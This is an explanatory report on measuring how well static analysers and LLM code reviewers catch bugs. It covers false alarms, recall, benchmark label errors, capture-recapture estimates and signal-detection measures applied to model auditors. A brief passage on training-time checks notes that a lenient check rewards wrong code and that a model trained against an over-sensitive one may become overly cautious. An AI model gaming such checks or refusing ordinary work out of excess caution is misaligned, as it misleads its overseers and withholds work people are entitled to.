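Missed bugs did less damage to Coverity's business than false alarms did. The article jokes that they don't matter because "they are invisible", then gives exceptions, such as customers who planted bugs to test the tool or checked whether it would find one that had recently hurt them. Even Coverity's developers had trouble seeing misses. A fault in their early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months before anyone noticed. The company's experience is good evidence about what makes people abandon a checker, but much weaker evidence about how much harm missed bugs do, since that harm fell on the customers.

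Google had similar trouble with FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the company first put nightly results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited because it was outside their usual workflow. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%, and Google concluded that many of the real bugs weren't important enough to fix. A third system posted the warnings as comments during code review. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in it.

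Google later set different limits on false alarms depending on where developers see them. Its C++ team found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it turned selected checks into errors that stop a program from building. A false alarm from one of these checks blocks correct code, so Google allows none. Developers can dismiss a review comment more easily, so the limit there is a looser 10%. Under the threshold rule, moving a check into the compiler raises C_alarm, so an alarm requires more certainty.

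People may also act on more reports when the explanation improves, even if precision and recall stay the same. One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week a developer complained that the check was wrong, but the check was right every time, because the function accepted only one type of placeholder. The complaints stopped once the team added that fact to the message.

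### Tools that rule out one kind of error

No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will go wrong, a result that goes back to Church, Gödel and Turing in the 1930s. An analyser that must give an answer for every program will therefore sometimes miss a bug or raise a false alarm, though its designers can rule out one of these errors.

École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a sound tool, meaning one that misses no bug in the class it covers. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero, in C programs that control aircraft and other machinery.

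Even in safety-critical work, engineers have tried hard to eliminate false alarms. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. A rate of just 1% would mean 1,000 doubtful cases in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone would have to resolve them all before the program could be proved free of run-time errors. The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the few remaining false alarms must be reduced to zero for both safety and industrial reasons.

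In November 2003, the static analyser Astrée checked the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight control software in 80 minutes and raised no alarms. Because Astrée is sound, meaning that it misses no run-time errors of the kinds it checks for, this amounted to a proof that none could occur. It was both sound and precise because it covered much less than an LLM checker attempts. It is tailored to control software and handles only C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Its proof also doesn't rule out other bugs, such as a wrong formula.

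In 2020, Peter O'Hearn developed incorrectness logic, a theory of the opposite guarantee. *Program analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Bruni and Gori (2024), compares it with Tony Hoare's older logic. Hoare wrote {P} c {Q} to state that if the program c starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, its final state satisfies Q. Q must cover every final state the program can reach from P, and it may also include states the program never reaches. In O'Hearn's [P] c [Q], the program must be able to reach every state in Q from P, but Q may leave out some reachable states.

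Take the program "if x is even, set y to 42", with y starting at 0, and let Q be "x is even and y is 42". O'Hearn's statement is true, because the program can reach every state that fits Q. Hoare's is false, because when x is odd, y stays at 0, which doesn't fit Q. O'Hearn's statement doesn't cover odd values of x. Similarly, an analyser based on his kind of statement can skip some of a program's paths to save time. Any error it finds is real, but it will miss the errors on the paths it skips. Ordinary testing has the same strength and weakness, as *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* points out.

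This suits a company where developers commit code more than 100,000 times a week, the scale Bruni and Gori use to motivate the approach. Their slides list "do not spam the developers!" as a design principle. *Finding real bugs in big programs with incorrectness logic* presents Pulse-X, an analyser built on these ideas. It found 15 new bugs in the encryption library OpenSSL, which the maintainers have since fixed. Pulse-X still needed a rule for deciding what to report, because a function may fail only when called in a particular way, and the program may never call it that way.

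LLM checkers don't guarantee that they will find every bug or that every bug they report is real. At any practical setting they miss some bugs and raise some false alarms, so users have to weigh the harm from each kind of error.

### How automated reviews change what people find

Effective recall assumes the reader either acts on a report or ignores it. Human reviewers also look for bugs themselves, and a checker's report can change how well they do it.

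In a controlled experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small Java and Python programs. They had 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem and told them that an automated tool had written it.

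| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones, which independent developers had rated the most severe. The extra problems from GPT-4 received the lowest severity ratings. Neither automated review saved time or made the developers more confident. Even with the complete review, they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

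The developers given GPT-4's reviews seem to have concentrated on the places it had pointed out. The reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If these developers had searched the code as well as those working alone, they should have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of 71%. They found 50% in total, so they caught only about one in seven of the problems that GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes a mean with medians, but it fits the narrower range of lines they commented on. Lack of trust doesn't explain the result, because they kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised.

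A missed bug may therefore do more harm than the threshold rule accounts for, since a person who reads the checker's report can also miss the bug as a result. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own.

The experiment used GPT-4, which is well behind current models, and programs of at most 528 lines. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than faulty behaviour. Developers given the complete review reported nearly everything in it. A current checker with higher recall might bring developers closer to that result, though it might still not save them time.

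People appear to be better at removing a model's false alarms than at finding the bugs it missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which contractors edited draft reviews by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. Together, the contractors and the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. Their joint reviews were much more thorough than those of contractors working without the model. When careful people will review the output, a checker that catches more bugs but raises more false alarms may be the better choice.

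Evidence from everyday work is mixed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied an LLM reviewer in industrial use, across 4,335 pull requests according to Yang and colleagues. Developers acted on many of its comments, and most thought it improved the code, although some worried that it missed critical problems a person would have caught. Pull requests took longer to close, and the number of human comments did not fall significantly. Some of the delay may have been time spent fixing real problems rather than dealing with false alarms.

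### When a machine handles the alarms

The case for precision depends on people losing patience with false alarms, so it doesn't apply to alarms that software handles. Suppose a second agent tries to write a failing test for every suspected bug, at a cost of 50 cents each. For a $5,000 bug, the probability threshold for passing a suspicion to that agent falls to 0.01%. If the first checker has a recall of 80%, the agent confirms 85% of the real bugs it receives, and people act on 90% of the confirmed reports, effective recall is 61%, compared with 45% for the quieter checker in the earlier example. The second stage can dismiss real bugs, so its recall matters as much as the first checker's.

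Training is another case in which no developer reads the verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues want the checks that score a model's code during training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even at the expense of more false alarms, which reverses their priority for a deployed reviewer. OpenAI accepts that these checks will be over-sensitive. A false alarm withholds a reward from correct code, whereas a missed bug rewards wrong code. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer intended. OpenAI trains its deployed reviewer separately, and warns that a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may become too cautious or adopt a stilted style that annoys users.

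Nobody has established how sensitive such a check should be. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Their search method generates 28 candidate reviews and picks the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it flags. A larger bonus produces longer reviews that report more real bugs and more false ones. They could not determine the best bonus size for training because collecting a new round of human data for each size was too expensive.

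Recall also matters more than precision when an agent rewrites its code until a checker passes it, as long as retries take little time and compute. The same is true when changes that the checker passes go into the product without human review. A missed bug then reaches the product, while a false alarm only sends the change to a person who would have had to review it without the checker.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this last type, called RADAR. Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. Over a year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within a day was falling. RADAR excludes sensitive code and runs a series of automatic checks, including an LLM review. The LLM approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out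 of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. A change that shows any sign of a bug goes to a person for review.

RADAR also uses a separate model to predict how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly production incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would still contain 40% of the incident-causing changes, though their incident rate would be less than half the average.

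Meta can trade missed bugs against reviewers' time by moving the cutoff on this risk score. Changes from automated jobs with a good safety record may skip human review if they are among the safest 50%. The limit is the safest 20% for other AI agents and, by default, the safest 5% for code written by people. Each part of the company can set its own limits.

Meta relaxed the cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, though Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate. The more than 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed had one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes, and developers undid them a third as often. Much of this difference may come from selection, because RADAR is meant to handle low-risk changes and Meta did not assign changes at random.

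Adams and colleagues conclude that the wider limit did not make the product less safe. Their figures can't establish that, because they combine all the changes RADAR reviewed. Testing the wider limit would require the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk, which would have gone to a person under the old limit.

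## Building a test that counts missed bugs

Measuring recall exactly requires a complete count of the bugs, and nobody has one for real software. Paina and colleagues tried to estimate the count for 17 repositories by fitting three standard curves to the pace at which maintainers had fixed bugs, then extending each curve. All three fitted the 18 months of data fairly well, but one implied that maintainers would eventually fix about 13,000 bugs and another about 748,000.

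In practice, recall is always measured on a reference set of bugs. The result depends on where those bugs came from, because each source leaves out some kinds of bug.

### Bugs from a project's own history

When developers fix a bug, the project's history records what they changed and usually why. A reference set built from past fixes contains bugs that mattered to somebody, but it leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed and known bugs that maintainers never fixed.

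If the unnoticed bugs are harder to see, recall measured on past fixes will overstate the checker's true recall. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later. Recall on past fixes can also be too low. Users report failures that appear only on a particular platform or on the screen, which a checker that mostly reads code may overlook. The same checker may find faulty arithmetic that no user has run into yet.

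Human review comments are a poor substitute for fixes as a record of bugs. Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 review threads and kept 865, about a tenth, that described a bug the developer then fixed. Many of the rest concerned style, naming or other matters of taste. A test that counted every comment as a bug would understate recall.

Using bugs that LLMs found and people confirmed, as OpenAI did to test its Codex reviewer, pushes recall up.

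Published vulnerabilities are better described than most bugs, but a test built from them leaves out ordinary faults and any security holes that maintainers fixed quietly. It also tends to overstate recall, because a model may have read about the flaw and its fix during training. Using private code, or flaws published after the model's training data ends, avoids this problem. Paina and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by testing whether models did better on bugs fixed earlier, and found none. The test was inconclusive for three models whose makers publish no training cut-off date.

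### Planted bugs and the AI Cyber Challenge

Someone who plants bugs in a program knows how many there are and where. The largest trial with planted bugs was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Competitors built systems that combined LLMs with older tools to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source projects such as Wireshark, which analyses network traffic.

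The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA had first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities, which would have made recall 77% for the same 54 finds, so someone has to check the count even when the bugs are planted.

The 86% is a union recall across seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025), the company whose system came second, reported finding 28 vulnerabilities, which is at most 44% of the planted ones. Reliability problems caused part of the shortfall. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the competition in *SoK* and found no activity from that system after the third of seven phases. Another system discarded a valid finding because it had run the program only once, and the program crashed only on the second run.

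The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand so that no LLM could have memorised them, and modelled them on past flaws. Systems had to trigger each one through a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to part of a project. This requirement leaves out bugs, such as a wrong total on an invoice, that produce no crash or other detectable failure.

It also made many of the vulnerabilities easy to find with older methods. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, which tries huge numbers of varied inputs, for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted bug. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities in at least one of three attempts. The organisers had made some easy on purpose, to test patching. Code changes with a planted bug were also short, at 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. So 86%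 probably overestimates recall on natural bugs.

Progress in finding planted bugs is also hard to measure unless the test stays the same. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities, a recall of 37% (DARPA, 2024). The systems surely improved by the final, but the challenges also changed, and the finalists had far more freedom in how they used computing power.

Researchers disagree about whether planted bugs are easier to find than natural ones. Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that planting bugs could help estimate how many real ones remain, but Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted bugs are much easier to find. McAleese and colleagues found the opposite when contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, as people had more trouble spotting those than the natural bugs in the comparison. However, a person had already caught every one of the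 natural bugs, which biases the comparison toward natural bugs that are easier to find. Whether planted bugs are easier or harder to find evidently depends on who plants them, so a team that uses them should also measure recall on some bugs it has already fixed.

Planting many bugs in one file lowers recall. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of vulnerabilities when each C file contained one, but 46% when each contained nine. The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may be less prone to stop searching early. Still, planting one bug per file is safer.

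### Hidden tests

A third approach is to use hidden tests to identify which programs are buggy, as Dong did. This takes little work and can be used on freshly written code. However, it leaves out every bug that the tests don't trigger, and if those bugs are subtler than the rest, the measured recall will be too high.

The programs that pass are not all correct, either. Zhang and colleagues gave two LLM agents the planted vulnerabilities, along with inputs that triggered them, and asked for patches. They then reviewed the patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the project's functional tests, and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. If a test set labelled that patch as correct, a checker that reported the fault would be counted as raising a false alarm.

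Faulty tests cause the reverse problem by labelling correct programs as buggy. A checker that rightly passes such a program appears to have missed a bug, so its measured recall is too low. In the audit of reward suites described earlier, about half of the programs that failed the stronger tests had no real bug.

### How wrong labels distorted earlier scores

For several years, researchers tested vulnerability detectors on large collections of single functions. They labeled a function vulnerable if a commit that fixed a vulnerability had changed it. But such commits often also change functions that were not vulnerable, for example to update how they call the repaired function.

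Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compiled manual checks of these labels in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. In BigVul, a widely used dataset, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. The figure was 60% for DiverseVul, the best of the automatically labelled sets, and 24% for Devign, where people had checked the commits but not the individual functions. The FFmpeg set that Guo and colleagues list, with 4,981 functions labelled vulnerable, comes from Devign, so bad labels partly explain that set's even split between vulnerable and secure code.

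In one dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data, so a detector could score well by memorizing them. BigVul contained identical functions with opposite labels. Most researchers also split their data at random, so detectors could train on later code and be tested on earlier code.

Ding and colleagues built a replacement called PrimeVul. It labels a function as vulnerable if it was the only one that the fix changed, or if an expert's published description of the flaw points to it. When checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. PrimeVul also removes duplicates and tests detectors on newer code than they trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 scored an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul. About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would have given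 an F1 above 5%.

The fall can't be attributed to the labels alone, because so much else changed at the same time. But it does mean that scores on the older datasets are a poor measure of how well a detector finds vulnerabilities. PrimeVul also has an important limit, because it shows the checker one function at a time and some vulnerabilities arise only from several functions together.

Newer benchmarks give the checker more of the project. Of those Paina and colleagues list, SWR-Bench uses pull requests, CyberGym-E2E uses past vulnerabilities that fuzzing exposed, and BountyBench uses projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. PROBE and CRBugBench also supply the whole repository. When a benchmark includes an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one, that input is much stronger evidence for the label than a list of changed functions.

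### Preparing the code and scoring the reports

The checker should see the code as it stood just before the fix, with no later commits, branches or tags and no internet access. Otherwise, an agent can look up the answer in the project's history or online.

When a test uses a snapshot of a whole repository, the builder must confirm that each bug already existed on the snapshot date. Paina and colleagues dropped a quarter of their remaining candidates at this step. If they had kept them, the test would have counted every checker as missing bugs that weren't in the code.

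When the test case is a pull request, the builder has to find the change that introduced the bug. Builders usually look for the commit that last touched the lines the fix altered, but that commit may only have tidied the code. Yang and colleagues had an LLM examine 1,168 matches made this way, and it kept 736.

The test also needs correct code to measure false alarms. A good choice is the repaired version of each buggy item, which differs from the original by little more than the fix. A model that only recognises the sort of code that tends to have bugs will flag both versions. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on such pairs from PrimeVul, even when it reasoned step by step. The repaired code may still contain other bugs, so someone should examine a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted,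 18 by DARPA's count or 25 by that of Zhang and colleagues.

The builder should next set the rule for deciding whether a report matches a known bug, before seeing any results. A rule that accepts any report about the right function will credit a checker that reported a different problem there. Paina and colleagues ask whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. Their LLM judge found about 98% of the matches that experts had confirmed and made almost no false ones.

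False matches can be measured with sham defects, which are descriptions of faults that the material does not contain. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) added six to the list for each design document. Three LLM judges then compared the reviewers' findings with real and sham defects in random order, without knowing which reviewer had written what. Any match with a sham defect is an error by the judges. If judges credit reviewers with a share s of the sham defects, and make the same mistake with real defects that the reviewers missed, then

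true recall = (measured recall − s) / (1 − s).

If measured recall is 55% and s is 10%, true recall is 50%. This correction is accurate only if the shams are as easy to confuse with real findings as the real defects are.

Finally, people should check a random sample of the labels. One of PROBE's developers checked 100 of its bugs by hand and rejected 12. An LLM agent rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six of those were among the 12, so the agent could not replace the manual check. If 12% of a reference set is wrong and a checker reports none of those items, a true recall of 80% will be measured as about 70%.

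### How many known bugs a test needs

Suppose a checker finds all 40 bugs in a reference set. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this happening would be (1 − m)^40, which falls to 5% when m is 7.2%. So a perfect score on 40 bugs is still compatible with a miss rate of about 7%, using a one-sided 95% bound. For n bugs and no misses, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. The bound is higher if the checker misses some:

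| Known bugs in the test | Highest plausible miss rate if it misses none | Highest plausible miss rate if it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12% |

In an earlier example, a team needed a recall of about 96% so that only 1% of the changes that passed would be buggy. To show that its checker reaches that recall, the team would have to test it on at least 74 known bugs, and the checker would have to catch them all. If it missed even one, the team would need a larger test.

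The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The earlier example of rare vulnerabilities in C code required a false alarm rate of about 0.16%. To establish that rate, a test must include about 1,870 correct functions and produce no false alarms on them, which is far more correct code than most teams would think to include.

These bounds assume that the bugs are independent draws from the kind of bug the team cares about. Five of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge were the same mistake repeated in one long function, so they gave the organisers little more information than one would have. Even if all 63 had been independent, finding 54 would be compatible with a recall anywhere from 75% to 92%. Running the checker again does not enlarge the reference set either. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, three reviews of 141 defects gave 423 chances to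 find a defect. The extra runs show how much the reviewer's results vary, but the sample still has only 141 defects.

### Estimating the bugs that no run found

A team without a good reference set can roughly estimate how many bugs its checker misses by running it twice. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

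Suppose the first run finds 50 real bugs and the second finds 40, with 20 in common. The second run found 20 of the first run's 50 bugs, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the bugs, there must be 100, since it found 40. In general, if the runs find n₁ and n₂ bugs with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The two runs found 70 different bugs between them, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither found.

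The estimate assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. Usually, some are much easier and both runs find those, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If a program has 40 easy bugs, each of which a run has a 90% chance of finding, and 160 hard ones, each with a 5% chance, a typical run finds 36 easy bugs and 8 hard ones, 44 in all. Two runs share about 33, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 59, when the true number is 200. The team would believe its two runs had found 94% of the bugs, when they had found 28%.

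Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested such estimates on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents independently. The estimates tended to be too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others and uses the number of inspectors who found each one. With three inspectors, the jackknife's estimates were still typically 27% too low.

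Several runs of one model probably miss more of the same bugs than several people do. One of the models in PROBE, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported 2,774 findings in an average run, and about 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another. From that overlap, capture-recapture would estimate a total of roughly 4,900. Ten runs produced 7,472 different findings, so the estimate was at least a third too low even for the findings this one model could report. Using a different kind of tool for the second run, such as a fuzzer, should reduce the problem.

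Other mistakes push the estimate up. The 7,472 findings include some false alarms, and those that appear in only one run make the overlap look smaller. Failing to match two descriptions of the same bug has the same effect. If the team in the first example recognised only 16 of its 20 shared bugs, it would estimate 125 instead of 100. The team should therefore confirm the findings and merge duplicates before counting.

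Mills's method uses the same formula, with the planted bugs as the marked animals. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and 25 natural ones. If natural vulnerabilities were as easy to find as planted ones, there would have been about 29, with only four undiscovered across 24 projects. That is hard to believe of software as large as Wireshark, which has almost five million lines of code. When findings are confirmed and carefully matched, it is safer to treat a capture-recapture total as a minimum number of bugs, and the recall calculated from it as a maximum.

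## Comparing models that report many bugs with models that report few

A model may have low recall because it cannot tell buggy code from correct code, or because it detects signs of bugs but seldom reports them. Recall alone does not show which is the cause. If the model seldom reports the bugs it detects, a different prompt may be enough, but if it cannot tell buggy code from correct code, the team needs to replace it or give it more information about the code.

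*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when an AI agent should call a tool. Two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct decisions when a call was needed and when it was not. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The similar scores hide the fact that, on this test, Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

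### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, has a separate measure for each of the two properties. In this theory, a checker forms a level of suspicion about each program and reports a bug when that level passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct programs and another, usually centred higher, for buggy ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is positive for a conservative model and negative for one that reports bugs readily.

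Both follow from recall and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 2 for 98%, about −1 for 16% and about −2 for 2%. The spreadsheet function for z is NORM.S.INV.

A checker with a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.5. Lowering its threshold until it catches 84% of the bugs makes it flag 50% of the correct code. Raising the threshold until it flags only 2% of the correct code reduces its recall to 16%. Its d′ is 1 at all three thresholds, so recall can range from 16% to 84% without any change in the checker's ability to tell buggy code from correct code.

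A checker with a d′ of 0 is guessing. Given one buggy program and one correct one, a checker rates the buggy one as more suspicious 76% of the time when its d′ is 1, 92% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 3.

How readily a model acts, called its criterion, seems to depend more on the particular release than on the model's size. Among the 44 open models that Dong, Hu and colleagues tested, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but the criterion showed no such pattern. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward acting and the other leaned against it. The researchers also shifted the criterion, without a significant change in sensitivity, by adjusting a model's internal activity and then training the model to imitate the adjusted version. Those experiments concerned tool use, but OpenAI's prompts for its Codex reviewer changed recall and precision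 in a similar way. If recall changes after a team upgrades its checker, the new model may simply report bugs more or less readily than the old one.

### Two auditors and two ways of counting

Dong's study of CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model audits code written by another company's model, shows that a single recall figure can be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 twice wrote Python functions for the same 540 short problems. Dong kept the 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden suite, and drew 150 at random from those that passed both. An auditing model then read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests and graded every finding as blocking or advisory. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading produced a blocking finding.

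CrossAudit's standard auditor is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Dong also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the company that made Haiku. Recall fell from 30.0% with Terra to 3.6% with Sonnet, but Sonnet also flagged far less correct code. When Dong counted advisory findings as well, Sonnet caught many more of the buggy programs than Terra did.

The table gives these and other results from the study, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates. The false alarm rate for a single reading by Terra is inferred from Dong's figures.

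| Auditor | Findings counted | Readings | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | Blocking | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Terra | Blocking | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Terra | Any | 8 | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Terra, with an added instruction | Blocking | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Sonnet | Blocking | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.04 | 1.81 |
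| Sonnet | Any | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Blocking | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Terra, Haiku and Astra pooled | Blocking | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Counting advisory findings lowered Terra's c slightly and left its d′ unchanged, as the theory predicts when a threshold moves. Sonnet's c fell much further, but its d′ also rose, from 0.04 to 0.64.

A possible reason is that Sonnet's severity grades did not help to tell which programs would fail the hidden tests. Sonnet wrote at least one finding about 65 of the buggy programs and 51 of the correct ones, and it graded a finding as blocking in 4 of those 65 and 5 of those 51. Picking one in ten of the programs with findings at random would have done no worse, flagging about six buggy programs and five correct ones. A severity grade expresses how much a fault matters, and a model can report a fault with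 high confidence but grade it as minor. Changing the severity required to flag a program is therefore not the same as changing the level of suspicion required, so d′ need not stay fixed.

Chance may also partly explain Sonnet's lower d′. Only four buggy and five correct programs were flagged, so a rough 95% range for that d′ is −0.5 to 0.6. The range would be wider if it accounted for programs that answer the same problem.

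For comparison, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether people or AI had written a set of texts. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. Sonnet's c moved by 1.72 and its d′ by 0.60, so its d′ moved more relative to its c.

The value of d′ can also vary with the threshold if the two bell curves differ in width, because the formula assumes they are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. If suspicion follows the same pattern and varies more among buggy programs than among correct ones, d′ rises as the checker becomes stricter, which would not explain why Sonnet's fell. Cacioli also used d_a, a measure that allows for unequal widths but needs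 results from several thresholds. A d′ from a single setting is best treated as a rough guide.

The comparison between Terra and Sonnet has another flaw, which Dong considers its most serious. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. CrossAudit ran Sonnet at a temperature of 0, so Sonnet gave almost the same verdict on each reading, while Terra's verdicts varied. Eight readings therefore added 19.3 points to Terra's recall and 3.0 to Sonnet's, widening the gap between them from 10.1 points after one reading to 26.4 after eight. The results don't show how much of that gap came from the models and how much from the sampling. Dong could not have corrected for temperature afterwards, because Cacioli found that changing it altered both sensitivity and the criterion.

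The comparison between Terra and GPT-6 Astra is the study's best evidence that one model was more sensitive than another. When each model had four readings, Astra's recall was 11.5 points higher (95% interval 2.9 to 21.3), and the two models' false alarm rates were about the same. However, Astra also reviewed the study's reports, including those that ranked it.

### More readings and a bolder instruction

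Reading each program eight times and accepting a flag from any reading nearly tripled Terra's recall but barely changed its d′. The effect was much like that of lowering the threshold. From the second reading to the eighth, recall rose by 1.6 to 1.7 points for every point added to the false alarm rate. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so Dong could not say where the gains would end.

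Pooling different models was less efficient than using Sonnet with its advisory findings counted. Together, the twenty readings by Terra, Haiku and Astra caught 48.2% of the buggy programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, while Sonnet caught more of the buggy programs and flagged slightly fewer correct ones.

Dong then added one sentence to the auditor's instructions that told it to find what the visible tests do not cover. Over eight readings, Terra's recall doubled to 60.9% and its false alarm rate more than doubled, to 36.7%. Most of the change was in c, which fell from 0.76 to 0.03. The rise in d′ from 0.47 to 0.62 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

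It is unclear whether the added sentence led to better code. In a separate trial, Haiku revised each program once after the audit. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the added sentence, but the interval ran from a 0.9-point loss to a 12.1-point gain.

An auditor can also flag a buggy program without understanding its bug. Dong kept the text of the findings from one of Terra's readings, which covered 9 of the 110 buggy programs. Two model judges compared these findings with the hidden failures and judged that Terra had described the real fault in five to seven of the nine. Recall based on flags alone therefore overstates how useful the findings are to a developer who has to repair the program.

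### Bugs that the specification did not settle

Terra, Haiku and Astra never flagged 57 of the 110 buggy programs. Two models then judged the specifications for these programs and agreed that 44 of the 57 did not determine the result that the hidden tests expected. A checker can hardly infer a bug when the program follows one reasonable reading of a vague specification. Terra's recall may therefore be higher on code with clear specifications.

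The support for this explanation is fairly weak, because no human judged any of the programs. One of the two models was the AI agent that designed the study. An earlier round of judging, with different questions, attributed 46 of the same 57 misses to edge cases that the visible tests did not cover. A third model rated the specification unclear for 63% of the missed programs and 43% of the caught ones, but it gave inconsistent answers on 4 of the 11 programs it judged twice.

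Dong also had a model add a rule to the specifications of 32 missed programs to fill the gap in each. The model saw the inputs that caused the failures but not the expected results. With the added rules, the auditor described the real fault in 9 of the 32 programs, compared with none under the original specifications and none when Dong added irrelevant text of the same length. In the other 23, the new rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five problems, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.06. The result is promising, but it does not establish that vague specifications caused the original misses.

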